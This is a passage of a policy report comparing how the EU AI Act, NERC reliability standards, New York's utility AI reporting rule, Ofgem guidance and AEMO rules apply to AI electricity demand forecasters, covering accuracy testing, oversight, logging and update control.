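According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose, so having staff check the forecasts doesn't by itself take a forecaster out of the high-risk category. Human involvement can only help a provider show that a listed system performs a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt the system under Article 6(3). A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its assessment and register the system.

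The Commission's treatment of alarms is confusing, because it includes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but excludes a very similar system whose findings a human operator checks. An AI alarm for faulty forecasts could therefore face stricter rules than the forecasting model. A rule that compares two forecasts with a fixed threshold would probably avoid this problem, because the Act doesn't count software that only follows human-written rules as AI.

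The draft also treats connected AI systems as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. If an operator connected a forecaster to an AI system that automatically disconnected customers to protect power lines, the two together could count as high-risk. The rules apply only if the user is a company that its government has identified as a critical entity. A national transmission operator is likely to be identified as one, but a small local utility may not be.

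The Commission also wants classification to take account of any backup that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This makes sense when estimating risk, but it means an operator with strong safeguards has a better argument that the Act doesn't require them. An operator that later weakened its safeguards would have to reconsider the classification.

#### Duties that apply anyway

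Companies that provide or use AI outside the high-risk category must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, Article 4 has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A short course could satisfy this duty without teaching planners when to distrust a forecast.

EU electricity law adds an indirect check on forecast accuracy. The 2017 guideline on system operation requires transmission operators to hold enough reserve to cover imbalances in each direction at least 99% of the time, based on at least a year of records. If a new forecaster caused larger imbalances, this requirement would eventually rise, but only after the imbalances had occurred. During the forecaster's first months, most of the records would still predate its use.

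### What high-risk status would require

If a court adopted the wide reading, or an operator used a forecaster in a clearly high-risk system, Articles 9 to 15 and 26 would apply. The Digital Omnibus moved the starting date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in certain regulated products follow in August 2028, so the Act will take full effect that year, according to *AI Act* (2025) from European Parliament Research.

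Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems, which the provider must meet. Article 26 sets obligations for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A utility that downloads Chronos-2 and builds its own forecasting system for its control room would normally be both provider and deployer.

| Article | Main requirement | What it could mean for a forecaster |
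|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and test it against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand | Tests in severe cold, on holidays and with missing meter data |
| 10 | Use relevant and representative training, validation and test data, suited to the place of use | Evidence that data from other places is suitable for this grid |
| 11 | Prepare technical documentation before use and keep it current | A file on the design, data, version and test results |
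| 12 | Record events automatically | Logs that help staff trace a bad forecast |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, including accuracy and known limits | Instructions that state when forecasts are less reliable |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against over-reliance and override it | A usable way to reject the forecast |
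| 15 | Achieve and declare appropriate accuracy, and make the system robust and secure | Published error measures and possibly a backup |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff with authority, check inputs under the deployer's control, monitor the system and keep logs | A control room with time and permission to switch forecasts |

The Act therefore requires both explanation and oversight, but the explanation only has to let staff interpret the output and use it properly. The provider doesn't have to choose an interpretable model or supply SHAP values. Clear instructions, well-calibrated prediction ranges and a record of response tests might be enough.

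It also sets no maximum error. A provider could choose average error as its main measure, meet its own threshold and still have a model that fails on the coldest evenings. Article 9 gives a regulator grounds to object, because severe cold is a foreseeable risk for a demand forecaster. Technical standards should eventually make such duties more precise. The Official Journal of the European Union cites delays in preparing those standards as one reason for amending the Act.

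Providers of high-risk systems for electricity supply normally assess their own compliance, whereas supporters of the fourth view want independent review. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but a small update to a forecaster's weights might not count as one, even if it changed the forecasts for extreme cold.

Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Investigations can take longer than that. FERC and NERC, for example, took about ten months to complete their report on Winter Storm Elliott. An operator that knew of an inquiry would presumably keep its logs, but one that discovered an unusual error much later might already have deleted them.

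### Gaps in the high-risk rules

Three exceptions would limit the Act's effect even if a forecaster were high-risk.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. It excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, and the Omnibus did not change this. A household that lost power after a bad forecast would therefore have no right under Article 86 to learn how the model contributed.

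The practical loss is fairly small. An operator that orders load shedding normally decides how many megawatts to cut, not which households to disconnect, and a forecast is only one of the inputs. Customers would gain more from a public investigation with access to the logs than from thousands of individual explanations. But because of the exclusion, they depend on a regulator or the operator to start that investigation.

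Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. But the duty doesn't apply to suppliers who release components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

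Amazon publishes Chronos-2 under an open-source licence, and a model that produces only numerical forecasts is unlikely to count as general-purpose. Amazon would therefore probably have no duty under Article 25(4) to help a utility that used the model in a high-risk system, even though the utility would have to show that the data was suitable. The utility could test the downloaded model, but couldn't find out whether the training data included the utility's past demand.

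A reviewer can check less of a hosted model directly than of an open one, but the supplier of a hosted model can't use the open-source exemption, so the utility would have a legal basis for demanding version numbers, details of known failure modes and access for tests. The non-commercial licence for TimesFM-3 probably doesn't count as free and open-source either.

The remaining exception is for older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules apply to a high-risk system put into service before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A privately owned operator could install a forecaster in November 2027 and avoid these duties as long as its design didn't change significantly. This gives the operator a reason to postpone improvements, and the Act doesn't specify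 whether replacing the model's weights counts as a significant design change.

### North American reliability standards

NERC's mandatory standards, which FERC approves in the United States, apply to the companies that plan and run the North American grid. In April 2024, NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* counted more than 100 standards and over 1,800 registered entities. The standards described below apply whether a forecast comes from a spreadsheet or a neural network, and none of them addresses AI.

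#### Next-day plans

TOP-002, the operations planning standard, requires transmission operators to study the next day's grid and plan for any limits it might exceed. NERC's definition of such a study lists load forecasts among the inputs and allows a third party to supply the analysis. A balancing authority, which matches supply with demand, must also have a next-day plan covering expected generation, trade with neighbours, demand patterns and reserves.

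An operator could use a pretrained forecaster for this work without asking permission. The standard doesn't set a maximum forecast error or require a backtest, a live trial or an explanation. An auditor can check that the operator made a plan and considered demand, but a plan based on a poor forecast could still comply.

#### Changes after the winter storms

After Winter Storm Uri, NERC expanded its TOP-002 standard to require balancing authorities to have a written process for extreme cold, effective October 2024. The process must explain how they identify extreme cold periods, set an adequate reserve margin and produce an hourly forecast of demand, weather, generation and reserves for the next five days.

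This requirement is the closest match in the standards to forecasting demand in a storm. But operators only have to describe their forecasting method, without showing that it worked in earlier storms. A balancing authority could adopt a zero-shot model whose history contained no severe cold and still meet the requirement.

NERC also tightened its rules for power plants. Its standard on cold-weather preparation, EOP-012, defines extreme cold at a plant as the lowest 0.2% of hourly temperatures recorded in December, January and February since 2000. This equals about four hours in an average winter:

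90 days × 24 hours × 0.002 ≈ 4.3 hours.

A forecasting rule could borrow this definition, so that operators couldn't choose a mild threshold after seeing the results.

A separate standard, TPL-008, requires planners to study at least once every five years how the transmission grid would perform in extreme heat and cold. Its requirements take effect in stages. These studies can show where the grid needs new equipment, but they don't test the model an operator uses to forecast tomorrow's demand.

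#### Data and model validation

Some standards address faults that investigators found in earlier blackouts. TOP-003 requires operators to specify what data they need from other companies, including how cold weather limits each power plant, and when they need it. TOP-010 requires operators to have procedures for checking the quality of real-time data, and transmission operators must also check the quality of the analysis they use to assess the grid. Operators must receive a warning if their alarm software fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

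These checks would catch some bad inputs to a forecasting model, such as a failed meter feed. They might miss an old temperature file, because the operator may not use that file to monitor the grid in real time.

NERC's MOD-033 standard requires planners to compare their simulations of the transmission network with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, and to have a process for resolving unacceptable differences. The standard does not cover demand forecasting models, but a similar rule for them would be easy to apply, since operators learn the actual demand every hour.

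MOD-031 comes closer to requiring an explanation. It allows planners and balancing authorities to ask other companies for the assumptions and methods behind their peak demand forecasts, and for a comparison of last year's forecast with actual demand. But it covers long-term planning forecasts, and no similar rule applies to forecasts used to set the next day's schedule.

#### Staff, records and software changes

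Operators must staff their real-time control positions with certified people, who have authority to act when the grid is in danger. This provides general human oversight, but the standards don't require a fallback forecast or training on when to distrust a model.

The record-keeping rules are also limited. Under TOP-002, operators keep next-day analyses for a rolling 90 days and operating logs for 12 months. An analysis from a cold spell in early January could be deleted by mid-April.

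Among current rules, the cybersecurity standard CIP-010 comes closest to controlling model updates. For the more important control systems, it requires operators to record software versions, authorise changes and check that changes haven't weakened security. It covers equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead forecaster would usually fall outside this limit, while one that feeds automatic five-minute dispatch might fall within it. Even if the standard applied, an update that doubled the forecast error could pass, because the required checks cover security, not accuracy.

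In its 2024 comments, NERC listed predicting demand and renewable output among the possible uses of AI, and suggested that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That could ease staff shortages but weaken human oversight. NERC favoured human oversight in a later white paper on AI in real-time operations, but the paper is not a mandatory standard.

### New York's reporting rule

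On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to require utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must explain how they use AI and which kinds of models they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due in 60 days, or on November 16 if the period began with the vote. National Grid, a large utility, said it would provide the inventory. Walton reports that the requirement covers electric, gas, and water utilities.

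The public discussion concentrated on uses other than demand forecasting. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions equipment inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The duty concerns a utility's use of AI in general, so it would still seem to cover a utility that buys power using an AI demand forecast.

The regulator could use the reports to find out whether many utilities depend on the same forecaster, but only if the reports name the model and supplier. Categories such as classical machine learning and generative AI are too broad for that purpose, and two utilities might classify Chronos-2 differently.

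The duty also falls on utilities, but a separate company, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the state's transmission grid under mainly federal regulation. The reports may therefore omit the forecasts that most influence which plants run.

Reporting also requires much less than validation. As reported, the rule doesn't require an accuracy test before use, an explanation of individual forecasts or human oversight. A twice-yearly report may arrive months after a supplier has changed the model. The reports do give the regulator a list of systems to ask about, which is a sensible first step when nobody has a complete inventory.

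### Ofgem's guidance in Britain

In May 2025, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It applies to AI across the sector, so it covers demand and renewable forecasting models whether or not they qualify as safety components.

Ofgem recommends clear responsibility for AI at senior level, an assessment of what could go wrong, and staff with the skills to manage the system. The effort should be in proportion to the risk, so a system operator that uses a forecast to schedule the country's power plants should do much more than a supplier that uses one to plan its call centre. Ofgem also treats transparency and human oversight as part of good practice.

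Ofgem's AI guidance is voluntary and adds no new licence conditions. It doesn't specify how accurate a forecaster must be, how long to test it or which records to keep. Companies must still meet existing legal duties when they use AI. If a bad forecast led an operator to breach its licence, Ofgem could act on the breach, and any failure to follow the guidance might help explain how it happened.

### Six duties compared

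The table compares these regimes on six duties. It also includes AEMO's rules for wind and solar farms that submit their own forecasts, because those rules require a forecast to pass a defined accuracy test before use. The duties in the EU column apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027, so they probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary demand forecaster. The table omits the bank supervisors' guidance because it doesn't apply to grid operators.

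| Duty | EU AI Act, if high-risk | NERC standards | New York | Ofgem guidance | AEMO rules for farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Registration and technical file | Evidence of compliance, nothing specific to AI | AI uses and model type, twice a year | Voluntary transparency | Identification number for each model |
| Accuracy test before use | Yes, with measures the provider chooses | No | No | Voluntary, no set threshold | Yes, errors no larger than those of AEMO's own forecast |
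| Explanation | Staff must be able to interpret the output | Methods behind long-term peak forecasts, on request | Model type only | Voluntary | No |
| Human oversight | Yes, by trained staff with authority to override | Certified control-room staff, no rule for forecasters | No | Voluntary | Control room can suppress a forecast |
| Logs | Automatic, kept for at least six months | Next-day analyses kept for 90 days | No | No set period | AEMO records and scores submitted forecasts |
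| Update control | New assessment after a substantial modification | Security checks on some control systems | No | Voluntary, in proportion to risk | Weekly scoring, but no separate trial for a new model |
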